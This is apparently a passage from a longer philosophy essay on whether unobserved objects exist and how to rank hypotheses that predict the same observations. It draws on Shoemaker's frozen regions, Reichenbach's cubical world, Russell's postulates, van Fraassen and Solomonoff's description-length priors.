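| Region | Usual gap between freezes | Freezes in each 59-year cycle | Gap between cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 19 | 4 years |
| B | 3 years | 14 | 6 years |
| C | 4 years | 11 | 8 years |

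Shoemaker prefers the rule without exceptions because it is simpler. A more specific reason to prefer it is that it explains why the long gap in every region is exactly twice the usual one. If there was a total freeze, an extra freeze fell in the middle of each long gap and nobody could count it. Under the skipping rule, we have to accept the doubling as a further fact about all three regions.

Shoemaker changes the story to answer anyone who still thinks the skipping rule simply describes what people see. Freezes now vary in length but always last more than six months, and they can partly overlap. Before each freeze, people in the region feel sluggish, and the longer the sluggishness lasts, the longer the freeze. In some sixtieth years, a region's observed freezing adds up to at most four months unless a total freeze is counted too, although the sluggishness beforehand lasted as long as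 it normally does before a seven-month freeze. A defender of the skipping rule must also make exceptions to the sluggishness rule and the six-month minimum, all in years when a total freeze is due. Shoemaker compares this to protecting the hypothesis that objects disappear when nobody is looking.

### Objections to the frozen year

The philosopher Ken Warmbrod turns induction against Shoemaker, as Morganti (2016) explains in *Relationism about Time and Temporal Vacua*. Every observation anyone in this world has made comes from a time when at least one region was not frozen. By induction, at least one region is always unfrozen, so there are no total freezes.

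Kierland asks, in *Time may pass even in a universe that doesn't change*, whether we should infer that somebody is always awake from the fact that nobody ever observes a time when everyone is asleep. We should not, because people have to be awake to observe anything, so they would never observe such a time even if there were one. Warmbrod's induction has the same fault, as does the argument for idealism that Perry criticised. The pattern of freezes is different. The regions did not have to freeze every third, fourth and fifth year for people to observe them, so discovering that they do is evidence about how the regions behave.

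Even so, the sample does not include any time when all three regions were due to freeze and somebody could check, so Shoemaker relies on simplicity to fill this gap. Benovsky (2012), in *The Causal Efficiency of the Passage of Time*, asks which kind of simplicity matters. The skipping rule needs slightly more complicated equations, but the other rule requires accepting the difficult idea of time without change. Morganti doubts that anyone has an objective measure of simplicity, and concludes that the evidence does not require the inhabitants to accept total freezes or to rule them out.

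Benovsky also asks how anyone could see a frozen region. If nothing in it moves, no light leaves it, so from outside it would seem to have disappeared. Shoemaker foresaw this difficulty and offered a version in which an opaque curtain seems to surround each frozen region. Everything behind the curtain looks the same before and after the freeze, so people infer that nothing changed. But the region might have stopped existing for a year and then come back as it was, which is our original problem. In this version, the inhabitants have to settle what happens behind the curtain before they can argue about total freezes.

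Another difficulty is what could end a total freeze. A single frozen region might start up again because of something that happens in a neighbouring region. If local freezes always ended that way, the observed ones would not have ended after a year had the neighbouring regions been frozen too. We could not then infer from them how long a total freeze would last, or whether it would ever end. The inference would fail for much the same reason as the one from plated lobsters to all lobsters.

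The cause cannot be the state of the world just before the freeze ends either. The world is in that same state throughout the freeze, so if the state were enough to restart things, it would have done so at the beginning. Shoemaker suggests that the cause might be that the world has been frozen for a whole year. We would not accept such a cause in our own world. If something always exploded after it had been red for an hour, we would look for a fuse. But Shoemaker sees no reason why people in a very different world could not come to accept it.

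Benovsky thinks we may already have examples of elapsed time causing a change. A radioactive caesium atom sits unchanged for a while and then decays, although nothing sets it off. But the comparison with the freezes is not very close, because they always end after exactly a year, while an atom that has lasted a week is no more likely to decay in the next second than one that formed a moment ago. The time that has passed therefore does not seem to bring the decay about.

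Morganti notes that Shoemaker times a freeze in one region with clocks in another, and that the theory of relativity makes it far from obvious that this is legitimate. Warmbrod (2017), in *Time, change and time without change*, argues that Shoemaker's original argument fails once we consider how people measure time, but that a revised version succeeds.

The story cannot prove that things continue unseen in our own world, because Shoemaker takes this for granted. He says we have excellent reasons to believe that the Earth would keep turning if everyone in the universe were asleep, and he uses this to defend the total freeze. But if we accept the story, Hume's objection looks too strong. The pattern that the inhabitants perceive in region A is imperfect, with a freeze every three years and then a longer wait once every 59 years. Habit cannot give them a reason to believe in a perfect pattern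 that nobody has ever perceived, but they still have some reason to believe in it, because it would explain the imperfect one.

We have less to go on with the candle. Shoemaker considers the idea that billions of years of total freeze have passed since lunch without leaving any trace. He does not find the idea contradictory, but he thinks believing it could never be sensible, because it could not be part of the simplest explanation of what we observe. A matched rival about the candle is in much the same position. The inhabitants remove an exception to their rules by accepting a total freeze every sixtieth year, whereas we would add one to ours by accepting that the candle vanished while we were out.

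## Can two theories fit every observation and still differ in probability?

When two hypotheses predict the same observations, making those observations doesn't change the odds between the hypotheses. But one may already have been more probable, and other evidence may bear on the odds. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach (1891–1953), who led a Berlin group that worked alongside the Vienna Circle, argued this in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). According to Wesley Salmon's *Ornithology in a Cubical World* (1999), Reichenbach regarded the book as his refutation of logical positivism, the verificationist philosophy associated with Vienna.

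One of his first examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who compared the speed of light in different directions in the 1880s and found no difference. Michelson couldn't see that the speeds were equal, so he inferred it from images in a telescope and readings from instruments such as thermometers. To do this, he had to assume that the temperature stayed much the same between readings and that the brass bars of his apparatus kept their length. His result therefore depends on claims about times when nobody was checking.

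Everyday statements also go beyond what anyone has checked. "There is a table in my room" implies that a book placed on the table will stay up. Without that implication, the speaker might be describing an image of a table formed by a concave mirror. Any such prediction could fail, so Reichenbach concludes that we can never completely verify a statement about a physical object. We can only give it a probability, which he calls its weight.

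This leads Reichenbach to a new rule about meaning, which Neuber (2021) explains in *Reichenbach*. Two statements mean the same only if every possible observation would give them the same weight. For verificationists, it is enough that the same possible observations would show them to be true or false. Under Reichenbach's rule, hypotheses that make the same predictions can still make different claims, as long as the evidence gives them different probabilities.

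Reichenbach illustrates the difference with a wall and a bird. A brick wall is just bricks in a certain arrangement, so we can restate anything we say about the wall in terms of bricks, and destroying the bricks destroys the wall. A bird's shadow is evidence of the bird, but the bird is still there when a cloud covers the sun and the shadow disappears. Phenomenalists think a table is made up of experiences as a wall is made up of bricks, while Reichenbach thinks our experiences are more like the table's shadows.

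### The cubical world

Suppose all human beings live inside a huge cube with walls of translucent white cloth. Birds fly outside. The sun casts their shadows on the ceiling, and a friendly ghost has set up mirrors that cast a second shadow of each bird on one of the walls. People cannot hear the birds, and a repulsive force keeps them away from the cloth, so they can never make a hole in it.

At first, Reichenbach says, people will think that the cube is the whole world and that dark spots run about on its surfaces. Then someone like Copernicus will point a telescope at the spots and see that they are shaped like animals and come in pairs. A long-legged shadow on the ceiling usually has a long-legged partner on the wall. The two travel along different paths, but when one wags its tail, so does the other, and if one loses its tail in a fight, the other loses its own at the same moment. This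 Copernicus concludes that each pair of shadows comes from a single animal outside the cube.

A positivist objects that everything Copernicus knows about birds comes from the spots, so "bird" is only another way of talking about a pair of spots. Reichenbach replies that without birds, the agreement between the spots would be an extraordinary coincidence.

Suppose that people watch one pair for fifty seconds. The ceiling shadow wags its tail in five of those seconds, and the wall shadow wags in exactly the same five. If the shadows have nothing to do with each other, and the wall shadow has a 10% chance of wagging in any given second, the probability that it matches the ceiling shadow throughout is

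$$0.1^5 \times 0.9^{45} \approx 0.00000009$$

If one bird casts both shadows, and they fail to match in only 1% of seconds, the probability that they match in all 50 seconds is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6. The likelihood ratio is roughly 7 million in favour of a single bird.

But the positivist can improve the theory by supposing that the ceiling shadow acts directly on its partner, so that whenever one wags or fights, the other has to do the same. This theory also gives the fifty seconds of shadows a probability of about 0.6, and it predicts the same shadows as the bird theory from then on. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore 1, as it was for the candle and its matched rival.

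Reichenbach's physicist claims only that a direct link is improbable, given what people have seen inside the cube. Whenever they have found two dark spots changing together on an ordinary screen, a third object has been casting both. Suppose instead that they had examined a hundred such pairs, and 99 came from a third object and one from a direct link. If the shadows on the cloth are like those pairs, the odds in favor of a bird start at 99 to 1, and they stay there because the two theories predict the same shadows. So two theories can agree about everything that anyone in the cube will ever see, and one can still be 99 times as probable as the other.

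If someone made a hole in the ceiling and saw birds through it, they could still say that the birds were images, formed where rays of light from the two shadows met in mid-air. That explanation would be very improbable, but not impossible. For Reichenbach, seeing the birds would make an already probable theory more probable, but not certain.

### Where do the starting odds come from?

The American philosopher Elliott Sober showed in 2011 that Reichenbach had used two different arguments here. One compares likelihoods. As Neuber sets it out, the observation is that the two shadows do something together more often than they would if they were unrelated. If each wags its tail 10% of the time, unrelated shadows should wag together only 1% of the time. The claim is then

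$$P(\text{observation} \mid \text{common cause}) > P(\text{observation} \mid \text{coincidence})$$

This is true, but it does not establish how probable a common cause is. If a sock thief had broken into my house, I would expect a sock to be missing, but I do not conclude from a missing sock that there was a thief. The comparison also leaves out the theory of a direct link, which makes the observation as probable as a common cause does. Reichenbach needs his other argument, which depends on prior probabilities, to counter that theory.

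For Reichenbach, a probability is always a frequency, meaning how often something happens in a series of cases. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher who otherwise shared this view, wrote in 1938, "Universes, with or without external worlds, are not so plentiful as blackberries." In 1939 he asked which frequencies inside the cube could be evidence about things outside it. People can count pairs of spots on their own screens, but they cannot count worlds to see how many have birds around them.

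It is also unclear which cases to count. Reichenbach recommended choosing the narrowest class for which there are adequate statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unhelpful and questions whether astrological theories should count when working out the prior probability of general relativity. In the cube, the class could be all pairs of matching shadows, or only those on surfaces that nobody can approach. People have many cases in the first class, but they have never found the cause of a match in the second. Even the count for the first class depends on what they happen to have built. If someone hangs one thin screen behind another, a spot on one can cause a spot on the other with no third object involved.

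The same difficulty arises for the candle. Every time somebody has looked in while a candle was getting shorter, there was a flame, but this sample again includes only watched minutes.

Sober hoped to strengthen the argument by adding experiments. People in the cube can only watch the shadows, but we can change our experiences by what we do. Someone sitting on a beach sees waves break and hears them crash. If they shut their eyes, they still hear the waves, and if they cover their ears, they still see the waves. So neither the sight nor the sound causes the other, and Sober infers that something else causes both. The person's intention to go to the beach, which he considers as a possible cause, does not explain why the sights and sounds match so closely.

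Someone who believes only in their own experiences could answer that an earlier experience of the beach caused both the later sights and the later sounds. Someone who thinks that unperceived things vanish can accept Sober's conclusion, because a wave that somebody can hear is still perceived. If the observer closed their eyes and covered their ears at the same time, they would have no sights or sounds to compare.

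Schwitzgebel and Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, tried a related experiment to test solipsism. The experimenter guessed whether each of 20 four-digit numbers was prime, taking about two seconds per number, then pasted the numbers into a spreadsheet that immediately marked the primes. Slow calculation by hand matched the spreadsheet on 19 of the 20 numbers and the guesses on 11. The natural explanation is that something outside the experimenter's consciousness did the calculations.

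A solipsist could say instead that the right answers simply appear, just as they would if a machine had worked them out. Schwitzgebel and Moore anticipate this reply and call such a theory "jury-rigged", because it matches the other theory's predictions and makes no new ones. That is a good reason for a scientist not to work with the theory, but not yet a reason to think it false. A newspaper that copies all its weather forecasts from the national weather service is no use to anyone who has the originals, but its forecasts are right just as often.

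### The positivist who buys life insurance

Reichenbach's argument works better when there is a sample that the doubter accepts. He compares two statements that I could make about my own death:

1. Things will go on as usual until I die, and they will go on afterwards.
2. Things will go on as usual until I die, and then they will vanish.

The statements "The world will continue after I die" and "The world will vanish when I die" predict the same experiences for the rest of my life. A positivist who bases all meaning on one person's experiences must therefore say that they mean the same thing. But many people like me have died, and the world did not vanish with any of them. Reichenbach thinks that this evidence makes the first statement much more probable than the second, and that nobody questions this sort of inference in physics.

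Reichenbach says positivists were usually offended when told that they did not believe in a world after their deaths, and pointed out that they had bought life insurance for their families. They also said they could distinguish "the world continues after my death" from "the world ends when I die", because if the world vanished when people died, they would have noticed when others did. Reichenbach answers that they had changed the second statement, which says that the world ends only at *my* death and continues as normal when anyone dies before me. He accepts that the positivists were serious about their insurance but doubts that their theory could explain why they bought it. Sober wonders who these positivists were, and Neuber thinks that hardly any philosopher fitted the description by 1938.

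Still, the example shows that a belief can affect what we do even if nothing we experience could confirm it. Someone who pays £10 a month so that their children will receive £200,000 will not live to see the money arrive. If the second statement is true, they have wasted the premiums and will never find out.

The inference from other people's deaths also applies to a room that only I have left. Other people have often left a room while I stayed, and the furniture did not disappear, so it probably does not disappear when I leave either. The inference does not extend to a room that everybody has left, because nobody has ever been in such a room to see whether the furniture was still there.

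### The man for whom things vanish

Reichenbach then imagines a man convinced that things stop existing whenever he stops looking at them. The man puts a kettle of cold water on the fire and comes back five minutes later to find it boiling. He explains that looking at the kettle produces it in the state it would have reached if it had been there all along. He looks at a tree, turns around, and sees only its shadow on the ground. He explains that trees have an after-effect, a shadow that lasts long after the tree has gone.

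To maintain this view, the man needs two sets of optical laws. One covers the things he is looking at and is the same as ours. The other covers everything else, and describes shadows without objects and things that appear intermittently at different stages of development. This is complicated, but Reichenbach sees that as long as the man always applies the right set, it will never conflict with anything he observes.

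Reichenbach concedes that probability gives us no argument against the theory that things vanish when the man looks away, provided the man holds that he is unlike other people. Other people seem to provide evidence against the theory. The man can see that a kettle stays where it is when his wife looks away, and if he is like her, it should stay when he looks away too. But he can reply that things remain when others look away and vanish when he does, so he must be unlike them. Reichenbach therefore can't call this theory possible but very improbable, as he did the direct link between shadows.

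This concession is surprising so soon after the discussion of life insurance. Someone who thinks the world will end when they die can also claim to be an exception, yet Reichenbach still drew a conclusion from other people's deaths. If a claim to be exceptional is improbable in one case, it seems improbable in the other. The difference may be that the man with the kettle treats his view as a fixed principle. A person who gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 will keep it whatever happens, because Bayes' rule can never lower a probability of 1. This explains why the person never gives up the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether 1 was a good probability to start with.

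Reichenbach's own answer is that the man speaks a different language. We normally describe unobserved things so that, as far as possible, they follow the same causal laws as observed things. Reichenbach calls this rule the postulate of the homogeneity of causality. The rule includes "as far as possible" because of dreams, where a house seen one night is usually gone the next. For things we see while awake, we can follow the rule by supposing that they exist between our observations.

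Under this rule, observers can still affect things. Someone who leans over a delicate instrument may warm or knock it. But body heat affects the instrument by the same laws as heat from a stove, and Reichenbach thought a uniform set of laws was possible even in quantum mechanics.

The man has given up this rule and adopted another, that things do not exist when he does not observe them. Reichenbach thinks that this is a decision about how to use the word "exist", so we can translate what the man says:

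| What the man says | What Reichenbach takes it to mean |
|---|---|
| Things do not exist when I do not observe them. | I do not observe things when I do not observe them. |
| Turning my eyes in a certain direction produces a thing. | I observe a thing when I turn my eyes in a certain direction. |
| Whenever I turn my eyes that way during the next hour, I will produce the thing or find a cause that prevents its existence. | It is very probable that the thing will exist during the next hour. |

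The first sentence is true but trivial. The second can be false, since somebody may have moved the thing. The third is the closest the man can come to saying that something is there while he is not looking. The cause it mentions might be a person standing in front of a stone whose shadow is still visible. But this sentence only gives evidence that the thing exists, and evidence can mislead, so the man still has no way to say that the thing is there.

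So the two languages are not equivalent. Someone who chooses the narrower one can no longer express many ordinary beliefs, including those that lead people to buy life insurance. Choosing between miles and kilometres, by contrast, makes no difference to how long it takes to travel from Istanbul to Los Angeles. Neuber explains that Reichenbach compared choices like the one between units to different roads to the same place, and distinguished them from choices that resemble a fork whose branches never meet again.

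### Is unobserved existence a convention?

If the man uses "exists" to mean "is observed by me", he disagrees with us no more than Albert disagreed with Barry about the word "sound". But a person who thinks that things vanish may not be using the word this way. We could say to the man, "I know that you can't see the kettle. Is it on the fire?" If he still says no, he is making a claim about the fireplace, not just repeating that he can't see the kettle, and Reichenbach has already admitted that probability does not refute that claim.

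Reichenbach argues that ordinary statements about things are not equivalent to statements about one's own impressions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that this argument does not fit his own test of when two descriptions are equivalent. It describes his belief in an external world as a posit, a guess that we adopt because it makes causal laws more uniform. In his system, we make the most basic posits before we have any evidence for them.

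Reichenbach later went further in this direction. In a 1944 book on quantum mechanics, and again in *The Rise of Scientific Philosophy* in 1951, he held that the world has several equivalent descriptions. He called a description "normal" if unobserved things follow the same laws in it as observed ones. We can learn from experience whether such a description is possible, but we are free to choose whether to use it. Once we adopt the rule that the laws are the same, we can use induction to work out what happened in the empty room, but not to justify the rule itself. Neuber concludes that Reichenbach's position was unstable and wavered between realism and a pragmatic view on which we choose whatever language is most useful.

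It would be odd if our choice of language settled whether an unwatched fire exists. Suppose I am leaving a cat in a cold shed for the day and could pay someone to put in a heater. On the continuity hypothesis, the cat will be cold and miserable for eight hours. On a matched rival, it will vanish when I shut the door and reappear in the evening, shivering as if it had been there all day, but it will not have suffered in between. Nobody will ever observe a difference, but whether I have a reason to pay for the heater depends on which hypothesis is true, and I cannot improve the cat's day by choosing a different language. Reichenbach held that a statement has as much meaning as we can use in deciding what to do, and by that standard the two hypotheses mean different things.

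If that is right, the rule about uniform laws can support belief in the unwatched cat only if uniform laws are more likely than laws that change when people leave. Herbert Feigl, a member of the Vienna Circle who shared Reichenbach's realism, raised this problem in 1950. He could see how to find the probability of one claim about the physical world when we take others for granted, but he doubted that the same methods could apply to the assumption that there is a physical world behind our observations.

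### Russell's five postulates

By 1948, Bertrand Russell had concluded that the methods of empiricists, who rely on experience alone, could not get us from experience to science. According to *Russell and Logical Empiricism* (2020), he contrasted his view with Reichenbach's in *Human Knowledge: Its Scope and Limits*, and based a weak form of realism on five postulates that experience cannot justify. *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science* describes this as the end of a long change. Between 1911 and 1914, Russell had tried to derive the basic concepts of physics from experience, but he was now asking what science needs in addition to experience.

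Here are the postulates in simpler words:

- **Quasi-permanence.** Very often, when something happens, something very like it happens nearby a moment earlier or later. A flame at one moment makes a flame at the next moment likely.
- **Separable causal lines.** We can often pick out a series of events, such as the history of one candle, in which one or two members tell us something about all the others.
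- **Continuity in space and time.** If one event causes another that is some distance away or some time later, a chain of events connects them without a gap.
- **Structure.** When events with the same complex structure occur around a centre, they usually come from one event of that structure at the centre. If everyone in a theatre hears the same speech, there is probably one actor giving it.
- **Analogy.** Suppose that A seems to cause B whenever we can observe both. Then if we observe one of them and have no way to check for the other, the other probably happened too.

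Reichenbach's bird is roughly a case of the fourth postulate. The third and fifth, continuity and analogy, bear most directly on the candle. A matched rival theory violates continuity, because it has the candle seen at eight determine the height of the one that appears at eleven, although nothing in the room connects them. Analogy supports the inference that a shorter candle probably had a flame on it earlier, even though nobody can now check. Someone who accepts these postulates therefore has good reason to think the candle burned in the empty room.

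It is harder to say whether we should accept them. Bradie (2022), in *The Development of Russell's Structural Postulates*, shows how Russell gradually came to think that his programme needed assumptions of this kind. *Reichenbach, Russell and Scientific Realism* (2021) notes that empiricists commonly reject principles that take us beyond experience as illegitimate, and say we should restate scientific knowledge in terms closer to experience. Phenomenalism tried to do that, but had trouble accounting for unobserved objects such as tables in dark mines. Norton (2026) still defends the idea that only experience can inform us of contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise), and relies on inductive inference to get from experience to the discoveries of science. But such an empiricist also has to say which inductions are good, and "lit" and "glit" fit our experience of candles equally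 well.

Russell defended the postulates by arguing that everyone already relies on them. Animals form expectations that fit the postulates long before anyone writes them down, and those expectations usually serve the animals well. This is true, but as with the chicks, it does not count against a matched rival. A doubter could propose a rival postulate that causal chains are continuous except when nobody is watching. Russell could reply that nobody reasons that way, but that is a fact about people and does not show what happens in the unobserved room. The postulates are useful mainly because they state exactly what we have to assume.

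### Believing in the candle but not in electrons

The Dutch-American philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out his constructive empiricism in *The Scientific Image* in 1980. On this view, scientists who accept a theory need to believe only that it is "empirically adequate", which means that everything it implies about observable things is true. They can use a theory about electrons every day without having an opinion on whether electrons exist.

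A thing is "observable" here if people would perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances, whether or not anyone ever does. The moons of Jupiter count, although astronomers see them through telescopes, because an astronaut could go and look at them. A charged particle in a cloud chamber does not count, because people see only the trail of droplets it leaves. The candle in the empty room is observable, since somebody could have stayed with it. So someone who accepts, in van Fraassen's sense, the usual theory of combustion believes that the candle was burning at half past nine, and believes it just as firmly as if a guest had been there.

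A theory on which the candle vanished differs from its rival about something observable, so at most one of the two is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen's definition clarifies what believing in the unwatched candle would involve, but we can't use it to determine which theory is adequate, because our evidence is still limited to what people have actually seen.

Many critics have objected that van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable arbitrarily. Grover Maxwell had argued in 1962 that looking through a window shades gradually into looking through spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one, with no point at which observation stops. Van Fraassen replied that a vague distinction can still be a real one. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly are not.

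A more serious complaint is that there is no clear reason why the line between observable and unobservable things should matter to what we believe. Reichenbach had made this complaint in 1938 against positivists who counted the experiences a person could have had at any time or place, but not those a person would have if their body were as small as an atom. A person can no more go back to half past nine yesterday evening than shrink to the size of an atom. Somebody could have been in the room with the unwatched candle, whereas no human being could ever have seen an electron. But it is hard to see why this difference in what human eyes can do should make the candle more likely to exist than the electron.

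Van Fraassen can answer that believing less is safer. A theory's claims about observable things are at least as probable as the whole theory, just as a candle is at least as probable as a candle with a gnome beside it. But we could use the same argument against believing that the candle burns unwatched. It is safer still to believe only that everything anyone sees will be as if the candle had burned, and to have no opinion about the empty room.

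Van Fraassen did not think that caution requires us to go that far. He held that rational people may choose how much to risk believing, and that going beyond the evidence in one place does not commit them to doing so everywhere. On this view, we may believe in the candle without believing in electrons, but someone else may just as rationally believe in neither. A reason to think that the candle was probably there, such as that uniform laws are more likely than laws with exceptions for empty rooms, would not depend on how good our eyesight is, and it may well be a reason to believe in electrons too.

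## Is the simpler account more likely to be true?

Russell argued in 1912 that simplicity favours belief in unseen things, using an example much like this one. A cat is asleep by the stove at noon and crying for food at the kitchen door at six, and nobody has seen it in between. If the cat existed all afternoon, it walked from the stove to the door and grew hungry as people do when they miss a meal. If it exists only while somebody sees it, it came into existence at the door already hungrier than it was at noon, and Russell found it odd that appetite should grow "during non-existence as fast as during existence".

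He also argued that a cat made of sense-data could not be hungry, because patches of colour can no more be hungry than a triangle can play football. This is a problem for phenomenalists, but a defender of a matched rival can avoid it by saying that the cat is a real, hungry animal whenever it exists, and that it comes back exactly as hungry as six hours without food would have made it. This rival predicts the crying as well as Russell's hypothesis does, so Russell can object only that it is more complicated. He thought that "every principle of simplicity" supported the ordinary view, but he did not say how to measure simplicity, or why simple accounts should be true more often than complicated ones.

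### What the ordinary world explains

Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, tried to show where the rival accounts become complicated. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, sets out the argument using a computer that causes all our experiences and holds a file for every object we believe in. In this scenario, when we think wind from a window moved a sheet of paper, a "wind" file actually activated a "paper motion" file, which gave us the same experiences. This scenario is more extravagant than a vanishing candle, but it likewise predicts the same experiences as the ordinary account.

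Vogel replies that the copy needs extra rules that the original does not. Two solid objects cannot be in the same place at the same time, and Vogel thinks this follows from what it is to be an object in space. In the computer, each file has some magnetic property that stands in for a location. Nothing about files prevents two of them from having the same magnetic property, so the computer hypothesis needs an extra rule against it.

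Perhaps solid objects keep each other out only because of forces between their particles, in which case the ordinary world needs a rule too. Vogel gives a better example from geometry. One side of a triangle is always shorter than the other two combined, and no force makes it so. But a computer can store three lengths that break this rule unless something prevents it. Hasan answers that a demon who deceived us by imagining a space in detail would have to imagine one that obeyed geometry, so this kind of rival wouldn't need to add the rule separately either.

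Hasan prefers to argue from perspective. A coin looks circular from the front, elliptical from most other angles, and like a line from the side. If there is a round coin, one rule of projection gives its appearance from every position. A computer that linked each position to its appearance separately would need a very long list. *Skepticism and Elegance* (2013), by Matthew Gifford, objects that Vogel's strategy ignores the gap between having certain properties and appearing to have them. That may be right, but the gap is the same for a candle that burns unseen and for one that vanishes, because both hypotheses agree about what happens when somebody is looking.

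The philosopher Laurence BonJour made a comparison in 2003 that fits the candle better. In some rival accounts, something represents the ordinary world and produces the experiences that world would have produced. According to Hasan, BonJour pointed out that such a rival succeeds only if the ordinary world would account for our experiences and the copying also works. The ordinary explanation needs only the first of these. BonJour put this tentatively, because a God who copied the world could not fail, and a condition that cannot fail does not make a hypothesis less probable. But most matched rivals have no such guarantee. In them, the candle comes back as if it had burned, and we have to accept without explanation that it always does.

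### Counting bits

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff suggested a way to quantify how much less probable a rival theory is, which we can't do with words such as "odd" and "complicated". We write each theory as a computer program in a fixed language and count the program's bits (zeros and ones). This count is the theory's description length.

To turn lengths into probabilities, imagine tossing a coin for each bit of a program. The chance of getting a particular program of three bits is 1/8, and the chance of getting a particular program of ten bits is 1/1,024. Each extra bit halves the probability. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, gives the general formula for the prior probability of a series of observations $x$:

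$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-l(p)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. The sum covers every program whose output begins with $x$. Solomonoff wanted to predict the next observation, and for that purpose we simply add the probabilities of two programs with the same output. To apply the method to the candle, we must also treat each program as a description of the world, including the parts that nobody sees.

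A program for the continuity hypothesis might start with a height of 20 cm, subtract 2 cm for each hour, and put a candle of that height in the room. The matched rival must include the same subtraction, because it has to produce a 14 cm candle when somebody comes back at eleven. It therefore needs the whole ordinary law plus a clause that removes the candle "except when observed".

Suppose that the language has a vocabulary of about a hundred words. Picking out one word then takes about 6.6 bits, so a three-word clause takes about 20. If the ordinary law takes $L$ bits, the prior odds on the rival against continuity are

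$$\frac{2^{-(L+20)}}{2^{-L}} = 2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

or about a million to one against. $L$ cancels out, so it makes no difference whether the laws of physics take a thousand bits or a billion. Embers, rulers and neighbours all have the same likelihood on both hypotheses, so the odds are still a million to one after any number of evenings.

A rival account could avoid the ordinary law by listing what people find, such as "14 cm at eleven on Tuesday". If people measure candles up to 20 cm long to the nearest millimetre, there are 200 possible readings, and listing one takes about 7.6 bits. A thousand readings take about 7,600 bits, and the list doesn't predict the next one. A law with an added clause takes far fewer bits, so it is the more serious rival.

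But the million-to-one odds are against only one rival, and there are many others. An unobserved candle might turn blue, or vanish only on Tuesdays. Hasan notes that we are justified in believing a hypothesis only if it is more probable than all its competitors together, but does not try to show that this condition is met. There are 1,048,576 different strings of 20 bits. If a thousand of them described matched rivals, the odds against all of them together would be only about a thousand to one. Longer clauses are individually less probable, but there are more of them. Continuity therefore remains much more probable than its rivals combined only if clauses that make no difference to what anyone sees are a small share of all possible clauses. This seems likely, because most random changes to a law of nature would have effects that people notice, but nobody has counted the clauses.

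### The photon that nobody can reach

The photon fired into empty space is a harder case than the candle, because after a certain time nobody on Earth could ever receive information about it. Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in the Implied Invisible* that we should believe the photon still exists, because description length measures the laws of a theory and ignores the amount of material that obeys them. A program for a universe with a hundred billion galaxies needs more memory than a program for one galaxy, but it can use the same equations. Extra galaxies therefore add nothing to the description length, while a rule that photons disappear when they get too far from Earth is an extra law and adds bits.

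Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, makes the same point using apples. We believe that apples on planets in other galaxies fall to the ground, although nobody can check, because one theory of gravity for all apples is simpler than a theory with separate laws for distant ones.

Enough evidence can still make complicated laws believable. Yudkowsky considers equations that take 100 bits to write down and so start with a probability of about $2^{-100}$. Suppose that they make ten successful predictions, each a thousand times more probable if the equations are true than if they are false. A factor of a thousand is about ten bits of evidence, so the ten predictions together offset the 100 bits. The clause that destroys distant photons also adds bits, but no observation can ever offset them.

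On this basis Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of believing in something invisible. We believe the laws of physics because they are the simplest equations that fit what people have observed. Those laws imply that the photon keeps going, so we should believe that at least as strongly as we believe the laws. This is belief in the implied invisible. Believing that a monster ate the photon, or even that it happened to hit a speck of dust, would be belief in an additional invisible, because no tested law implies it. Yudkowsky advises leaving such ideas at the probability they started with.

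This distinction is useful, but it gives us no reason to believe in the photon that is independent of simplicity. Yudkowsky says that the photon's disappearance would violate the conservation of energy. One commenter on the essay objects that people adopted that law because of what they had observed, and would have to give it up if energy could disappear. "Energy is always conserved" and "energy is conserved within our reach" have passed the same tests, but only the first implies that the photon still exists. We can call the photon an implied invisible only once we have chosen the first law, and we choose it because it is shorter.

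A large universe also makes the program somewhat longer. Another commenter points out that a program has to specify where we are in the universe before it can predict what we will see. Picking out one planet from $10^{24}$ takes about 80 bits. This hardly affects the case of the candle, because removing one candle from one room would barely reduce the number of bits needed to specify our location.

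These odds matter to anyone deciding whether to launch the colony ship. Suppose it would carry 10,000 people, and the only reason to launch it is the good lives they would have after arriving. Someone who thinks the ship is as likely to vanish as to survive once it is out of reach should expect to lose 5,000 of those lives on average, while someone who puts the odds at a million to one against vanishing should expect to lose about one hundredth of a life. The two may disagree about whether to launch, although neither will learn who was right.

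The case for the ship's continued existence is also stronger than the case for the candle's. The passengers can see the ship, so a law that removes only what nobody perceives would leave it alone. A law that removed the ship would have to remove whatever is out of reach of Earth in particular, and specifying Earth would take more bits. The passengers would have just as much reason to believe a similar law that removed Earth.

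### The choice of language

All these figures assume that we have already chosen a language for writing programs. Suppose that in one language the basic command for putting an object in a room means "there is a candle". In another, the basic command means "there is a candle while somebody is looking", and a programmer who wants the candle to stay has to add "and also when nobody is looking". If each extra clause takes 20 bits, the comparison comes out like this:

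| Basic command | Continuity | Matched rival | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is" | 1,000 bits | 1,020 bits | A million to one for continuity |
| "There is, while observed" | 1,020 bits | 1,000 bits | A million to one for the rival |

This is the trouble with "lit" and "glit" again, in a form that affects probabilities.

Computer scientists reply that the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so a theory's lengths in two languages differ by at most the length of the translator. But a translator can easily be longer than 20 bits, so the theorem allows both rows of the table. Sterkenburg (2026) also notes in *Solomonoff induction* that, for a given sequence of data, we can pick two machines so that the difference between them is as large as we like.

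*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the usual defence, which is that predictions stop depending on the choice of language as observations accumulate. Giving the computer all our existing scientific knowledge at the start can speed this up. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) accepts that the different priors converge, but argues that this is not enough to justify the method. No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, and the computable approximations do not always converge.

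The defence would fail for the candle even if all predictions converged, because they are only predictions of the next observation. Speakers of both languages already agree that there will be 14 cm of candle at eleven, and more data cannot reduce their disagreement about its state at half past nine.

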